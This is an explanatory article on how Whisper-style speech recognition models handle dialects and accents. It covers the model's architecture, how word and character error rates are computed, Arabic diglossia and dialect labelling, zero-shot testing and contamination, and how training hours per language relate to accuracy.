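# How Whisper-style speech recognition models hold up on dialects and accents

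## Whisper, word error rate, and the difference between a dialect and an accent

Automatic speech recognition (ASR) turns recorded speech into written text. Dictation software, video captions and voice assistants all depend on it. Whisper is a family of speech recognition models that OpenAI released in September 2022. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2022) describe in *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* how they trained it on 680,000 hours of internet audio paired with existing transcripts. Anyone can download the models and run them for free. They work in dozens of languages without further training, and many people and products use them unmodified.

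Whisper transcribes standard speech well, but its transcripts are often much worse for people who speak a regional dialect and for some who speak the standard language with an accent. OpenAI acknowledges "disparate performance on different accents and dialects of particular languages" in the model card for *Whisper large-v3-turbo*, the technical description published with the model. Judging the size of that gap requires knowing how the model works, how researchers count its mistakes, and what a dialect is, which is the hardest of the three to define.

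### How Whisper transcribes a clip

OpenAI's Whisper processes audio in 30-second windows. According to its documentation, it pads shorter recordings to that length and slides the window along longer ones. Suppose a clip contains 30 seconds of a woman in Cairo telling a friend about her day.

The software first resamples the audio to 16,000 measurements per second, which gives 480,000 numbers for the 30-second clip. From these it computes a log-Mel spectrogram, a grid with time along one side and frequency along the other. Each cell holds the loudness of one frequency band at one moment, on a logarithmic scale. The Mel scale spaces the bands roughly as human hearing does, close together at low frequencies and further apart at high ones. The original models use 80 bands. Each column covers 25 milliseconds of sound and starts 10 milliseconds after the previous one, so 30 seconds give 3,000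 columns. This step involves no linguistic analysis and processes a vowel the same way as a cough or a passing car.

The first half of the network, the encoder, takes in this grid. Two small layers of sliding filters combine neighbouring columns, and the second moves two columns at a time, which leaves 1,500 positions of 20 milliseconds each. A stack of Transformer blocks, the kind of layer used in large language models, then lets every position draw on every other. The network can therefore interpret an unclear consonant using the vowel after it, or the way the same speaker pronounced a similar sound ten seconds earlier. The encoder outputs 1,500 lists of numbers that describe the sound in context and contain no text.

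Writing the text is the work of the second half, the decoder. It produces one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word from a fixed list of roughly fifty thousand. At each step it computes a probability for every token on the list, using the encoder's output and the tokens it has already written. If X is the audio and y₁, y₂ and so on are the tokens, the probability of a whole transcript is

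P(y₁ … yₙ | X) = P(y₁ | X) × P(y₂ | y₁, X) × … × P(yₙ | y₁ … yₙ₋₁, X)

The first tokens are instructions and labels. After a marker that opens the transcript, the decoder predicts a language token, one of 99 in the original models. For the Cairo clip this should be Arabic, though a user who knows the language can set it by hand. The next token sets the task, which is either to transcribe in the speaker's language or to translate into English. Unless a further token turns time markers off, the decoder also marks the start and end of each phrase in the text, rounded to 20 milliseconds. The transcript itself comes next, followed by a closing marker. Radford and colleagues chose this format so that a single model could do jobs for which engineers had previously chained several programs together.

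The language token matters for dialects because Arabic has only one. Egyptian, Moroccan and the formal Arabic of news bulletins all share it, so the user can't use it to select one of them. The model also gets the token wrong fairly often, and everything the decoder writes afterwards depends on it. On Fleurs, a test set of sentences read aloud in 102 languages, the best Whisper model identified the language correctly 80.3% of the time for the 82 languages covered in its training.

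Radford and colleagues describe Whisper's decoder as an "audio-conditional language model", meaning that it predicts the next piece of text from both the audio and the text so far. During training, they sometimes also gave it the transcript of the preceding stretch of audio, hoping it would learn to use that text where the audio was ambiguous. For example, "their" and "there" sound alike, so only the surrounding words show which one is correct.

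The same mechanism can produce text that has no basis in the audio. Early Whisper models tended to transcribe speakers' names that were plausible but almost always wrong. Many web transcripts include speakers' names, so the models had learned to predict them. OpenAI fixed this by briefly training the models further on transcripts without names. It suspects that Whisper sometimes invents phrases for a similar reason, because the model mixes predicting the next word with transcribing the audio.

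If the training transcripts mostly contain standard words and grammar, Whisper's decoder will give an unfamiliar dialect word a lower probability than a similar standard word before it takes the audio into account. This is a reason to expect trouble with dialects, but the expectation needs testing. Radford and colleagues suspected that the strong decoder explained part of Whisper's robustness, but wrote that they did not know how much of the benefit came from the encoder and how much from the decoder.

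Two researchers who test the same Whisper model can get different error rates if they use different settings for choosing tokens. The simplest method is to take the most probable token at every step. For long recordings, the team instead kept five candidate transcripts at once (beam search). They also had the software try again with some randomness when a transcript looked too improbable or too repetitive, since Whisper can get stuck repeating the same text.

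### Sizes and versions

Whisper comes in several sizes. OpenAI's memory and speed figures are approximate, and the speeds are relative to the large model, for transcribing English on one type of graphics card.

| Model | Encoder layers | Decoder layers | Parameters (millions) | Memory | Relative speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| tiny | 4 | 4 | 39 | 1 GB | 10× |
| base | 6 | 6 | 74 | 1 GB | 7× |
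| small | 12 | 12 | 244 | 2 GB | 4× |
| medium | 24 | 24 | 769 | 5 GB | 2× |
| large | 32 | 32 | 1,550 | 10 GB | 1× |
| turbo | 32 | 4 | 809 | 6 GB | 8× |

The four smallest also exist in English-only versions, which tend to do better on English, above all at the tiny and base sizes.

"Large" refers to three Whisper models with the same number of parameters, so a test result for "Whisper large" is ambiguous without the version. The first came out with the original series, and the second, large-v2, followed in December 2022, according to Mintlify's copy of OpenAI's *Model card*. OpenAI trained large-v2 for 2.5 times as many passes over the data and added three techniques that randomly alter training so that the model relies less on any one detail. SpecAugment blanks out strips of the spectrogram, stochastic depth skips layers, and BPE dropout varies how words split into tokens. Most of the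 results in Radford and colleagues' paper are for large-v2.

OpenAI released large-v3 in November 2023. According to the model card for *Whisper large-v3*, the spectrogram now has 128 frequency bands instead of 80, and Cantonese has its own language token. The larger change was in the training data, which consisted of one million hours of web audio with transcripts and four million hours that large-v2 had transcribed. OpenAI reports 10% to 20% fewer errors than large-v2 across a wide variety of languages. But where large-v2 mistranscribed dialect speech in those four million hours, or rewrote it in the standard language, large-v3 was trained to treat the result as correct.

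OpenAI released large-v3-turbo, known as the turbo model, in September 2024. It cut the decoder of large-v3 from 32 layers to 4, then trained the smaller model for two more passes over the transcription data. This extra training left out the translation data, according to the announcement quoted by lawwu (2024) in *Whisper large-v3-turbo*. Wolfram's *Whisper-V1 Multilingual Turbo* reports accuracy close to that of large-v2 in most languages, with some loss in Thai and Cantonese. That such a large cut did so little damage suggests that much of the recognition happens in the encoder, though the extra training complicates the comparison. OpenAI describes the loss as "minimal degradation", but that judgement is about whole languages, and accuracy on a dialect could fall without much effect on the average for its language.

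Whisper is no longer OpenAI's most accurate speech recognizer. In July 2026 the company began offering GPT-Transcribe through its paid online service. *OpenAI引入两种转录模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reported that the new model had an error rate of 19.27% on 22 languages of Common Voice, a collection of sentences that volunteers read aloud, compared with 40.37% for the hosted version of Whisper. However, Whisper's weights remain public, and anyone can run them on their own computer or adapt them.

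### Two other designs

Encoder-only models, which have no decoder, label each short frame of sound with a letter or a blank. A fixed rule then merges repeated letters and drops the blanks, so CC–AA–T becomes CAT. These models are trained with connectionist temporal classification (CTC). Because each label depends on the audio and not on the labels before it, they learn little about which words tend to follow one another. Tabrej, Deb and colleagues (2025) explain in *Automatic Speech Recognition in the Modern Era* that such models often need a separate language model to do well.

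Some newer systems attach a speech encoder to a full large language model of the kind behind chatbots. A small connecting layer converts the encoder's output into the form the language model uses for text input, and the language model then writes the transcript. It has learned far more about what people usually write than Whisper's decoder has, which may help it recover an unclear word but may also lead it to replace an unusual one.

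If all of these designs do equally badly on dialect speech, the sound itself is probably the cause, but if the models that best capture written language do worst on dialect words, that suggests the problem is in how they turn speech into text.

### Counting the errors

To score a transcript, researchers compare it with a reference, which is a transcript of the same recording that a person made. A program lines up the two texts, word against word, in the way that needs the fewest changes. It then counts the words that match (hits, H), the words that the model replaced with others (substitutions, S), the words that it left out (deletions, D) and the words that it added (insertions, I). The number of words in the reference, N, equals H + S + D. The standard measure is the word error rate (WER):

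WER = (S + D + I) / N

The character error rate (CER) is the same calculation on characters. Match error rate (MER) changes the denominator to include the insertions:

MER = (S + D + I) / (H + S + D + I)

Suppose a man says "he was working in the garden all day" and a model transcribes it as "was workin in the garden all day long".

| Reference | he | was | working | in | the | garden | all | day | – |
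|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | – | was | workin | in | the | garden | all | day | long |
| Count | D | H | S | H | H | H | H | H | I |

The reference has eight words and the output has three errors, so the WER is 3/8, or 37.5%. Six words match, so the MER is 3/(3 + 6), or 33.3%. The reference has 36 characters including spaces, and turning it into the output takes nine edits: three to delete "he" and the space after it, one to delete the g, and five to add a space and "long". The CER is therefore 9/36, or 25%.

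The three errors differ in severity. Leaving out "he" loses information, while "long" hardly changes the meaning. "Workin" may be exactly what the man said, and it counts as an error only because the reference transcript has "working". If the transcript had "workin", the standard spelling would be marked wrong instead. To reduce such penalties, researchers usually convert both texts to one spelling and punctuation convention before scoring them, a step called text normalization.

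WER can exceed 100%. If someone says "yes" and the model writes "yes thank you very much", the output has four insertions against a one-word reference, so the WER is 400%. The MER for the same output is 4/5, or 80%, and it can never exceed 100%. In dialect tests, a model that keeps writing long after the speech ends in a few recordings can raise the WER of a whole dataset.

Whisper large-v2 has a WER of 2.7% on LibriSpeech, a standard test of people reading English books aloud, and 17.6% on CallHome, a collection of ordinary English telephone conversations. An error rate for dialect speech is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what kind of recording it comes from.

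### Accent, dialect and language

An accent is a difference in pronunciation. When a woman from Glasgow reads a newspaper article aloud, she uses the words and grammar on the page, but a listener from London hears different vowels and a stronger r. A dialect also differs in words and grammar. A Yorkshireman who says "I were sat there while five" means he was sitting there until five o'clock. An American could catch every word and still be puzzled, because "while" can mean "until" in Yorkshire. A German can often guess at the meaning of a Dutch headline, but Dutch and German are separate languages because each has its own standard form, dictionaries and spelling rules.

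An accent makes recognition harder because familiar words are pronounced in unfamiliar ways. A dialect adds unfamiliar words and constructions, and also raises the question of what the correct transcript is. If a model transcribes the Yorkshire sentence as "I was sitting there until five", it preserves the meaning exactly but replaces three of the six words, for a WER of 50%.

Researchers do not always distinguish accent from dialect. Sullivan, Elmadany and colleagues (2026), who assembled 31 Arabic speech datasets into one framework called Arab Voices, treat a regional accent as mainly phonetic variation within a shared vocabulary and grammar. They warn that geographic labels can confuse it with dialect. Their inventory, for example, lists Egypt as the country for both the Arabic part of Fleurs, where people read formal Arabic aloud, and the Egyptian CallHome recordings, where people chat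 on the telephone in Egyptian Arabic. Pooling the two under the label "Egypt" would average accented standard speech with dialect, and the resulting error rate would not show how well a model handles either one.

The distinction between a dialect and an accent is unusually sharp in Arabic because of diglossia, in which people use one variety of their language for writing and formal occasions and a markedly different one for everyday talk, and nobody grows up speaking the formal variety at home. The formal variety of Arabic is Modern Standard Arabic (MSA), which children learn at school and which is used in newspapers, news broadcasts and official speeches. In daily life, the roughly 450 million native speakers use regional varieties. English has no close equivalent, since many English-speaking families speak something close to the standard at home.

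Varieties of Arabic can differ considerably. "What do you want?", said to a man, is *mādhā turīd* in MSA, *ʿāyiz ēh* in Cairo, *shū biddak* in Damascus and *shnu bghīti* in Casablanca. The words themselves differ, so adjusting for pronunciation can't turn one phrase into another. Arabic also has accents. An Egyptian reading MSA aloud may say *gadīd* for *jadīd*, "new", with the hard g of Cairo, but the sentence is still MSA.

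People also mix MSA and dialect. A guest on a television programme may open with a formal phrase and shift into dialect as the conversation becomes more relaxed, so recordings vary in how dialectal they are. Sullivan and colleagues therefore ran two programs over the transcripts, one that estimates how dialectal each sentence is and one that classifies each sentence as MSA or dialect. The estimates can be used to find collections that are labelled as dialect but whose transcripts look much like MSA.

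### Disputed boundaries and missing spellings

No linguistic test settles where a dialect ends and a language begins. Whether people can understand each other doesn't always match how languages are named. Norwegians and Swedes can mostly understand each other, but officially they speak different languages. A Moroccan and an Iraqi who each keep to the speech of their home towns may struggle badly to understand each other, though both will say they speak Arabic. A shared religion, a shared written standard and national borders have all influenced these names. Speech also tends to change gradually from one town to the next, so any boundary on a map is partly a choice.

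Whisper's language tokens reflect such choices. Cantonese and Mandarin speakers cannot understand each other without practice, yet the first Whisper models had a single token for Chinese. Cantonese got its own token with large-v3, although the way people speak it had not changed. Whisper has only one token for Arabic, while the international standard ISO 639-3 has separate codes for Egyptian, Moroccan, Gulf and other kinds of Arabic. Sullivan and colleagues' benchmark covers 14 of these codes.

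Arabic specialists also disagree on how to divide the dialects. Some datasets group speakers by broad region, such as the Gulf or North Africa, others by country, and a few use finer divisions. Country labels work poorly for a place like Saudi Arabia, which has several major dialects. When Sullivan and colleagues tried to standardize the labels for their benchmark, they had to exclude any dataset whose label, such as "Maghrebi", could match more than one code. Two published error rates for "Gulf Arabic" may well come from different groups of speakers.

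Even when everyone agrees on the dialect, there may be no agreed way to write it. Many dialects lack the dictionaries and schoolteachers that fix the spelling of standard languages, so people who write them in text messages or subtitles improvise. An Egyptian writing "I told him" (pronounced roughly *ʾultilu*) can follow formal Arabic and use two words, *qlt lh*, or join them as *qltlh* (Arabic script normally leaves out short vowels). He may also change the first letter, because Cairenes pronounce the old q as a catch in the throat. Any Egyptian reader will understand all of these spellings.

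A scoring program treats *qlt lh* and *qltlh* as different text. If the reference has the first and the model writes the second, the program counts one substitution and one deletion against a two-word reference, so the WER is 100% even though every letter is correct. The character error rate (CER) is 17%, because the only error is a missing space, which is one of the reference's six characters.

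## What a zero-shot test measures

Researchers usually measure Whisper's error rate on a dialect with a zero-shot test. This means that they run the model as OpenAI released it, without first training it on any examples from the test dataset. In many cases, the model's original training data probably included speech in that dialect anyway, since it contained hundreds of thousands of hours of web audio, but this is very hard to check.

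### Four tests that are easy to confuse

A team that wants to know how well a model transcribes Moroccan Arabic could test it on MGB-5. *N-Shot Benchmarking of Whisper on Diverse Arabic Speech Recognition* (Talafha, Waheed and Abdul-Mageed, 2023) describes this dataset as 10.2 hours of speech from 93 YouTube videos, including comedy, cooking and sports.

In a held-out test, researchers train the model on most of the MGB-5 videos and test it on the rest. The test clips are new to the model, but they may share presenters and microphones with the training clips, and their transcripts probably follow the same spelling habits. A cross-dataset test removes those advantages by training the model on other data, such as Moroccan telephone calls, and then testing it on MGB-5. Because the researchers chose the training data, they know what speech the model was trained on.

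A zero-shot test of Whisper is like a cross-dataset test in which someone else chose the training data and has not made it public. Whisper's 680,000 hours of training audio may include Moroccan cooking videos, and these could include some of the 93 test videos. Calling Moroccan an unseen dialect is a much stronger claim, because it means that the training data contained no Moroccan Arabic from any source. Running the model as released can't establish that.

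The type of test also affects how much spelling counts. Radford and colleagues point out that harmless differences in style lower the scores of zero-shot models the most, because these models have seen no examples of a dataset's transcription style. A model trained on part of MGB-5 learns its transcribers' spellings along with the sounds of Moroccan speech. If it then beats Whisper on the rest of MGB-5, some of the improvement may come from matching those spellings. This matters more for a dialect with no standard spelling than for English.

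### The comparison with human listeners

Radford and colleagues preferred zero-shot tests because models trained on LibriSpeech, a set of recordings of people reading books, still made far more errors than humans on other kinds of recordings, despite low error rates on LibriSpeech itself. In 2015 the developers of Deep Speech 2 reported a WER of 5.3% on LibriSpeech's clean recordings, against 5.8% for humans. They suspected that a general-purpose system had little room left to improve on clean read speech, but within about six years the best result was 1.4%.

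Radford and colleagues suspect that much of this puzzle comes from testing people and machines on the same material after very different preparation. The machine has been trained on LibriSpeech, with its attempts corrected against the official transcripts, while a person transcribing a LibriSpeech clip has had no such practice. The human score therefore measures performance on unfamiliar material (out-of-distribution), while the machine's score measures performance on material like its training data (in-distribution). A machine can raise its in-distribution score by learning quirks of the collection that are useless elsewhere. In an earlier case from computer vision, further training on the image collection ImageNet raised a model's accuracy there by 9.2% without improving its average accuracy on seven other collections.

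The argument explains well why the models that do best on LibriSpeech do worse than expected on other recordings, but testing Whisper is still not the same as testing a person. Whisper's training audio would take more than 77 years to play without a break. People also bring experience to a recording. An American transcribing an American telephone call has heard such calls for decades, and might do badly on a call between two Glaswegians. A figure for human performance on a dialect therefore means little without knowing who was tested.

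The Whisper paper compares the models with human transcribers in two ways, neither designed to test dialect speech. The first compares the models' scores on several English datasets with those of one person. The second uses 25 English recordings of broadcasts, calls and meetings, which Radford and colleagues also sent to five professional transcription services. Whisper came impressively close to the professionals. The best service, where people worked with computer assistance, had a WER 1.15 percentage points lower than Whisper's, and the purely human services were less than a point ahead.

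### Overall and effective robustness

Radford and colleagues use two measures of how well a model holds up on varied recordings. Overall robustness is its average performance across many datasets. Effective robustness, which Taori and colleagues introduced in 2020 for image recognition, also takes account of the model's score on one reference dataset. Researchers plot a number of ordinary models, with the error rate on the reference dataset along one axis and the average error rate elsewhere along the other, and fit a trend to them. If β(x) is the average WER that the trend predicts elsewhere for a model with a WER of x on the reference dataset, then

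effective robustness = β(WER on the reference dataset) − average WER on the other datasets

A positive result means that the model makes fewer errors elsewhere than its reference score would lead one to expect.

Radford and colleagues used LibriSpeech as the reference because so many released models had trained on it. They compared Whisper large-v2 with a version of wav2vec 2.0 that had the same WER, 2.7%, on the clean LibriSpeech recordings. Wav2vec 2.0, developed by Facebook's researchers, first learns from audio without transcripts and then needs further training to produce text. This version was trained to do so on 960 hours of LibriSpeech. On the other datasets, wav2vec 2.0 averaged a WER of 29.3% and Whisper 12.8%. Whisper made 55.2% fewer errors on average when the reduction is calculated separately for each dataset.

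The paper's appendix gives results for more models, two of which somewhat change the overall results. The figures below are WERs in percent, with each model using its simplest decoding method.

| Dataset | wav2vec 2.0 Large | wav2vec 2.0 Large, "robust" version | Whisper large-v2 | NVIDIA Conformer-CTC Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LibriSpeech, clean | 2.7 | 2.6 | 2.7 | 2.1 |
| Fleurs, English | 14.6 | 11.8 | 4.4 | 8.2 |
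| Switchboard (telephone) | 28.3 | 19.8 | 13.8 | 8.2 |
| CallHome (telephone) | 34.8 | 23.4 | 17.6 | 11.3 |
| CORAAL (interviews) | 35.6 | 29.4 | 16.2 | 13.5 |
| AMI meetings, distant microphone | 67.6 | 61.6 | 36.4 | 39.9 |
| Average of 13 datasets, without LibriSpeech clean | 29.3 | 23.7 | 12.8 | 12.0 |

The robust version of wav2vec 2.0 was pre-trained on a wider mix of audio. It scores almost the same as the other version on LibriSpeech but averages a 23.7% error rate elsewhere, so Whisper's advantage over it shrinks to about 46% fewer errors, which is still large. The NVIDIA model has a slightly better average than Whisper, but NVIDIA trained it on a mixture of existing speech datasets. Where that mixture included the training portion of a test dataset, NVIDIA's figure is a held-out score, while Whisper's is zero-shot.

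Using LibriSpeech as the reference also helps Whisper. Wav2vec 2.0 was trained on LibriSpeech and Whisper officially was not, so equal scores on it don't mean equal ability. If OpenAI trained Whisper further on LibriSpeech and only its score there improved, its effective robustness would fall, even though it would work no worse for any user. For someone who wants captions for a dialect video, the error rate on that kind of video matters more than the error rate on LibriSpeech's audiobooks.

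In other languages, Whisper did not always beat earlier models. On Multilingual LibriSpeech, a set of audiobooks in several European languages, its average WER was 7.3%, compared with 9.7% for the best earlier model. On VoxPopuli, a set of speeches from the European Parliament, Whisper's was 13.6%, compared with 8.1% for the best earlier model. Radford and colleagues suspect that the other models had an in-distribution advantage on VoxPopuli, because they learned from a lot of its audio and had more of its transcribed speech to train on.

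### African American speech in the suite

All 13 datasets in the robustness comparison are English, so the 55.2% figure doesn't measure how well Whisper transcribes Moroccan Arabic or Swiss German. Radford and colleagues did include one collection of dialect speech, 231 interviews from the Corpus of Regional African American Language (CORAAL). African American English has its own grammar as well as pronunciation. In "she been married", for example, a stressed "been" means that she got married long ago and is still married.

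Whisper large-v2 had a word error rate of 16.2% on CORAAL, less than half of wav2vec 2.0's 35.6% but six times Whisper's own rate on LibriSpeech. Readers would judge the model very differently depending on which comparison they saw.

The factor of six does not measure the effect of dialect alone, because LibriSpeech speakers read from a page while CORAAL speakers talk to an interviewer. Whisper's 16.2% on CORAAL lies between its results on the two collections of telephone conversations in the table. In *Back to Basics*, Tay, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested seven systems, including Whisper large-v3, on read and conversational recordings in four languages. In English, the average WER was 4.1% on read speech and 19.9% on conversation. In Chinese, the average character error rates were 7.8% and 14.6%. Isolating the effect of African American English would require interviews with speakers of other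 varieties, recorded in much the same way.

Whisper's error rate on CORAAL also depends on how the software is run. On short clips, large-v2's rate drops from 16.2% to 14.2% when the software considers five candidate transcripts and retries doubtful passages. On the full-length interviews the clips were cut from, the rate was 22.0% with the simplest method and 19.1% with all the safeguards Radford and colleagues added for long recordings. The NVIDIA model did better than Whisper on the short clips, at 13.5%, but worse on the full interviews. It has no decoder, so its result on the clips fits the suspicion that strong knowledge of written English doesn't help much with dialect speech. The evidence for that is weak, though, because it comes from one model on one dataset and the training data differed too.

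### Contamination

Contamination means that a model's training data contains test material or near copies of it. This makes the model look better than it is, because it can partly recall the answers. The risk is obvious for a recognizer trained on web audio, since many test sets also use recordings from the web.

OpenAI has not published a list of what Whisper trained on. Radford and colleagues write that they compared the training transcripts with those of the evaluation datasets they thought were at higher risk of overlap, and removed duplicates. The only dataset they name is TED-LIUM 3, a sensible choice because it consists of TED talks, which TED publishes online with transcripts. They had no reason to check test sets they did not use, and their evaluation list does not include MGB-5 or MGB-3, a similar collection of Egyptian YouTube programmes. Comparing transcripts would also miss some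 copies. If a Moroccan video had captions in MSA and the test set had a word-for-word Moroccan transcript, the two texts would look quite different even though the audio was identical.

Researchers disagree about whether Whisper was trained on two of the best-known test sets, Common Voice 9 and Fleurs. Talafha and colleagues write that both are known to be part of Whisper's Arabic training data, but cite no source. Radford and colleagues list both as evaluation datasets and state that they tested Whisper "without using any of the training data for each of these datasets". Talafha and colleagues most likely mistook the list of test sets for a list of training sets. There is no good reason to believe that OpenAI deliberately trained the 2022 models on either one.

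Parts of these test sets may still have entered Whisper's training data by accident. Common Voice and Fleurs are downloadable collections of short clips, so a program that gathers captioned audio from web pages is less likely to pick them up than a TED talk. But the clips are recordings of people reading existing texts, which may also appear in other recordings. Talafha and colleagues give two examples from the Arabic part of Common Voice that both come from the Quran. Recitations of the Quran with on-screen text are common online, so Whisper may well have learned such verses from those and have little trouble with them in a test. OpenAI's 2022 statement also covers only the models in that paper, and the company trained large-v3 the following year on a far larger collection.

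Contamination can make the measured gap between standard and dialect speech too large or too small. If the standard sentences are familiar to the model and the dialect clips are new, the standard error rate is too low and the gap looks bigger than it is. If the dialect clips come from YouTube videos that were in the training data, the dialect error rate is too low and the gap looks smaller than it is. Without the training data, nobody outside OpenAI can say which effect is stronger. Radford and colleagues raise a similar doubt about the commercial systems they compare with Whisper, some of which may have been trained on the public datasets used in the comparison.

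### Whether anyone can show that a dialect is unseen

Talafha and colleagues call the dialects of Algeria, Jordan, Palestine, the United Arab Emirates and Yemen "unseen", and found that Whisper did badly on most of them. In the body of the paper they only "hypothesize" that these dialects may not have been in the training data. It is hard to believe that all five were completely absent. The test clips came from soap operas that the researchers found as online videos, and it would be odd if OpenAI's collection of captioned Arabic audio had missed all five countries. Whisper also repeatedly wrote the Arabic for "subscribe to the channel" where nobody had said it, which they attribute to leakage from the training data. That phrase suggests that Whisper trained on captions from Arabic video channels. It doesn't show that the test clips were in the training data, but it makes a complete absence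 of everyday Arabic less plausible.

High error rates can't settle whether a dialect was in the training data. A model may do badly on Yemeni Arabic because it was never trained on any, or because it was trained on fifty hours of it with captions in Modern Standard Arabic. It is circular to infer from the errors that the dialect was unseen and then explain the errors by the fact that it was unseen.

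OpenAI has the training recordings, but its pipeline sorted them only by language. To check whether an Arabic dialect is missing, it would need to run a dialect classifier over all the Arabic audio or pay people to listen to it, and either method would run into disputes over where one dialect ends and the next begins. Even then, it would be difficult to say confidently that the data contains none of a dialect. It is more reasonable to claim that the dialect is probably rare in the training data, which is a matter of degree.

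It is much easier to show that a model hasn't trained on the test recordings than to show that it hasn't trained on the dialect. A model can't have trained on speech that people recorded after its developers finished collecting data. The Arabic benchmark ALMIEYAR, for example, uses newly recorded speech. Once the recordings are public, however, later models may train on them. Organizers can avoid this by keeping the test set secret and running other people's models on their own server. Both methods ensure that the model hasn't memorized the answers, but its training data may still have included the dialect.

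### What developers tested in December 2026

Since Whisper's comparison with wav2vec 2.0, testing speech recognition models on many datasets has become routine. *Open ASR Leaderboard* (2025) compares more than 60 models on ten datasets, and separately compares models on German, French, Italian, Spanish and Portuguese. Its developers argue that no single dataset is enough, but even a large set of datasets can leave out the same speakers.

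*MAI-Transcribe-2.5*, on the transcription model Microsoft announced on December 3, 2026, gives as its main accuracy result an average word error rate (WER) of 4.5% on Fleurs across 64 languages, better than OpenAI's GPT-Transcribe and Whisper large-v3. The Arabic part of Fleurs is Modern Standard Arabic, so a good score there doesn't measure how well the model handles the Arabic people speak at home. Microsoft left Serbian out of the average because some models write it in Cyrillic and others in Latin letters. Dialects without a fixed spelling have the same problem on a smaller scale, since a model may spell a word differently from the reference transcript.

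Microsoft also reports first place on a leaderboard from the company DavidAI that uses unscripted conversations between native speakers of 21 languages. Some of those speakers presumably use dialect, but the overall rank doesn't show accuracy for any one group. The remaining accuracy tests use English and Chinese meetings and a benchmark called WildASR. The announcement contains no separate result for any dialect.

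WildASR, a speech recognition benchmark by Tay and colleagues, covers English, Chinese, Japanese and Korean, and has accent tests for the first two. Microsoft describes it as synthetic, which is misleading because all the source recordings are of real people and only some of the distortions, such as echo and telephone compression, are artificial. The English accent test uses people with foreign accents. The Chinese one uses regional varieties of Mandarin and leaves out varieties that Mandarin speakers can't understand, such as Cantonese. Although both are called accent tests, they measure rather different things, because regional Mandarin can differ from the standard in its words as well as its sounds.

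Whisper large-v3 had a word error rate of 4.1% on the accented English and a character error rate of 51.0% on the regional Mandarin. Five of the other six systems had character error rates between 37.9% and 62.5% on the Mandarin. Human listeners averaged a 4.7% error rate on clips from across the whole benchmark, so the recordings are mostly clear enough to understand.

Zero-shot results for models that take written instructions can also depend on how those instructions are worded. Tay and colleagues gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro ten differently worded requests to transcribe the same clips. The standard deviation of its error rate across the ten requests was 13.7 percentage points on the regional Mandarin, but at most 0.6 on each of the English sets. Two teams that worded their requests differently could therefore report very different zero-shot figures for the same model on the same Mandarin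 recordings.

The exception on regional Mandarin was Qwen2-Audio, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, with an error rate of only 7.5%. Tay and colleagues think this probably reflects broader Chinese training data. It could also reflect contamination, since they took the clips from KeSpeech, a public dataset that Qwen2-Audio may have trained on.

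## How much speech of each variety the models were trained on

Training emphasis means how many hours of each variety of speech a model was trained on and how those hours were transcribed. Suppose two models each train on 200 hours of conversation in Cairo, one with captions that keep the speakers' words and the other with captions in Modern Standard Arabic (MSA). The first model learns to write Egyptian words, while the second learns to replace them with MSA.

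### What went into Whisper

The 2022 Whisper models were trained on 681,070 hours of audio. Nearly two thirds of it (438,218 hours) is English speech with English transcripts. Another 125,739 hours pair speech in other languages with English text, so that the model learns to translate. The remaining 117,113 hours are speech in other languages with transcripts in the same language. Radford and colleagues write that these hours cover 96 languages, but their chart lists only 74. The rest probably have only translation data.

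The training data includes about 739 hours of transcribed Arabic speech, or 0.6% of the non-English total. Swedish has nearly three times as much, though it has only about 10 million speakers. Another 2,286 hours of Arabic speech are paired with English text. These presumably help the encoder learn Arabic sounds, but they don't train the decoder to write Arabic.

The table sets the hours for some languages beside the word error rate (WER) of Whisper large-v2 on Fleurs.

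| Language | Hours of transcribed speech | WER on Fleurs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| English | 438,218 | 4.2 |
| German | 13,344 | 4.5 |
| Spanish | 11,100 | 3.0 |
| Swedish | 2,119 | 8.5 |
| Arabic | 739 | 16.0 |
| Hebrew | 688 | 27.1 |
| Welsh | 73 | 33.0 |
| Hindi | 12 | 21.5 |
| Galician | 8.9 | 15.4 |
| Bengali | 1.3 | 104.1 |

OpenAI has not published training hours by dialect. Talafha and colleagues point out that nobody knows which varieties the 739 hours of Arabic contain. The recordings could be almost entirely news broadcasts or half Egyptian drama.

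According to *Effects of Speaker Count, Duration, and Accent Diversity on Zero-Shot Accent Robustness* (2025), nearly 70% of the English training data that Common Voice volunteers labelled with their accents is American, around 25% is from England, and about 5% covers all other accents. Whisper's English training data may be more or less varied than this.

Running a dialect classifier over the audio would give only a rough count of the speech in each variety. *GigaSpeech 3* (2026), a project that trains recognizers on several Arabic dialects, describes errors in automatic dialect identification as a practical bottleneck. Short clips are especially hard to classify, and longer ones are sometimes misclassified too.

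### Sixteen times the data for half the errors

Radford and colleagues plotted each language's WER on Fleurs against its hours of transcribed training speech, with both on logarithmic scales. The points lie fairly close to a straight line, with a squared correlation of 0.83. The slope of the line implies that WER halves for every 16-fold increase in hours. If H is the number of hours and c is a constant, then

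WER ≈ c × H^(−1/4)

because the fourth root of 16 is 2.

At this rate, cutting a WER of 40% to 20% takes 16 times the data, and cutting it again to 10% takes another 16 times, or 256 times in total. A language with 10 hours would need 2,560, and one with 100 hours would need 25,600, which is more than Whisper had for Chinese, its largest language after English. Each added hour helps most when a language has little data, since going from 1 hour to 16 should help as much as going from 1,000 to 16,000.

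Some languages in the table fall far from the line. Hebrew has more than 50 times as many training hours as Hindi but a higher error rate. Radford and colleagues noticed that many of the languages that did worse than expected, including Hebrew, Telugu and Korean, have their own scripts and are only distantly related to the European languages that dominate the training data. They suggest that such languages may benefit less from training on the others, that Whisper's way of splitting text into tokens may suit them badly, or that their transcripts may be worse.

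A correlation across languages also can't show what would happen if one language got more data. Radford and colleagues came closer to testing this by training medium-sized models on random fractions of the dataset. With 3,405 hours across all languages, the average WER on Fleurs was 92.4%. Each doubling up to 54,486 hours removed about a fifth of the errors, slightly more than the 16-fold rule predicts, and brought the average down to 36.4%. The final step to the full dataset multiplied the hours by 12.5. The rule predicts a WER of about 19% at that point, but the average only fell to 29.2%. Radford and colleagues could not tell whether the model was too small or trained too briefly to use that much data, or whether the benefit of adding more was running out.

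In *OWLS*, Chen, Tian and colleagues (2025) found a looser relation between training hours and error rates. They trained 13 Whisper-style models on up to 360,000 hours of public recordings in 150 languages. Hours per language explained only about half of the variation in error rates on Fleurs, and they concluded that no single rule relating data to error rate fits all languages. Spanish and Italian, whose spelling follows pronunciation closely, often reached low error rates with less data than English or French. The kind of data mattered too. Korean, Polish and Dutch had stopped improving as the hours grew from about 22,000 to 180,000, then improved a great deal when the team added recordings from a new source.

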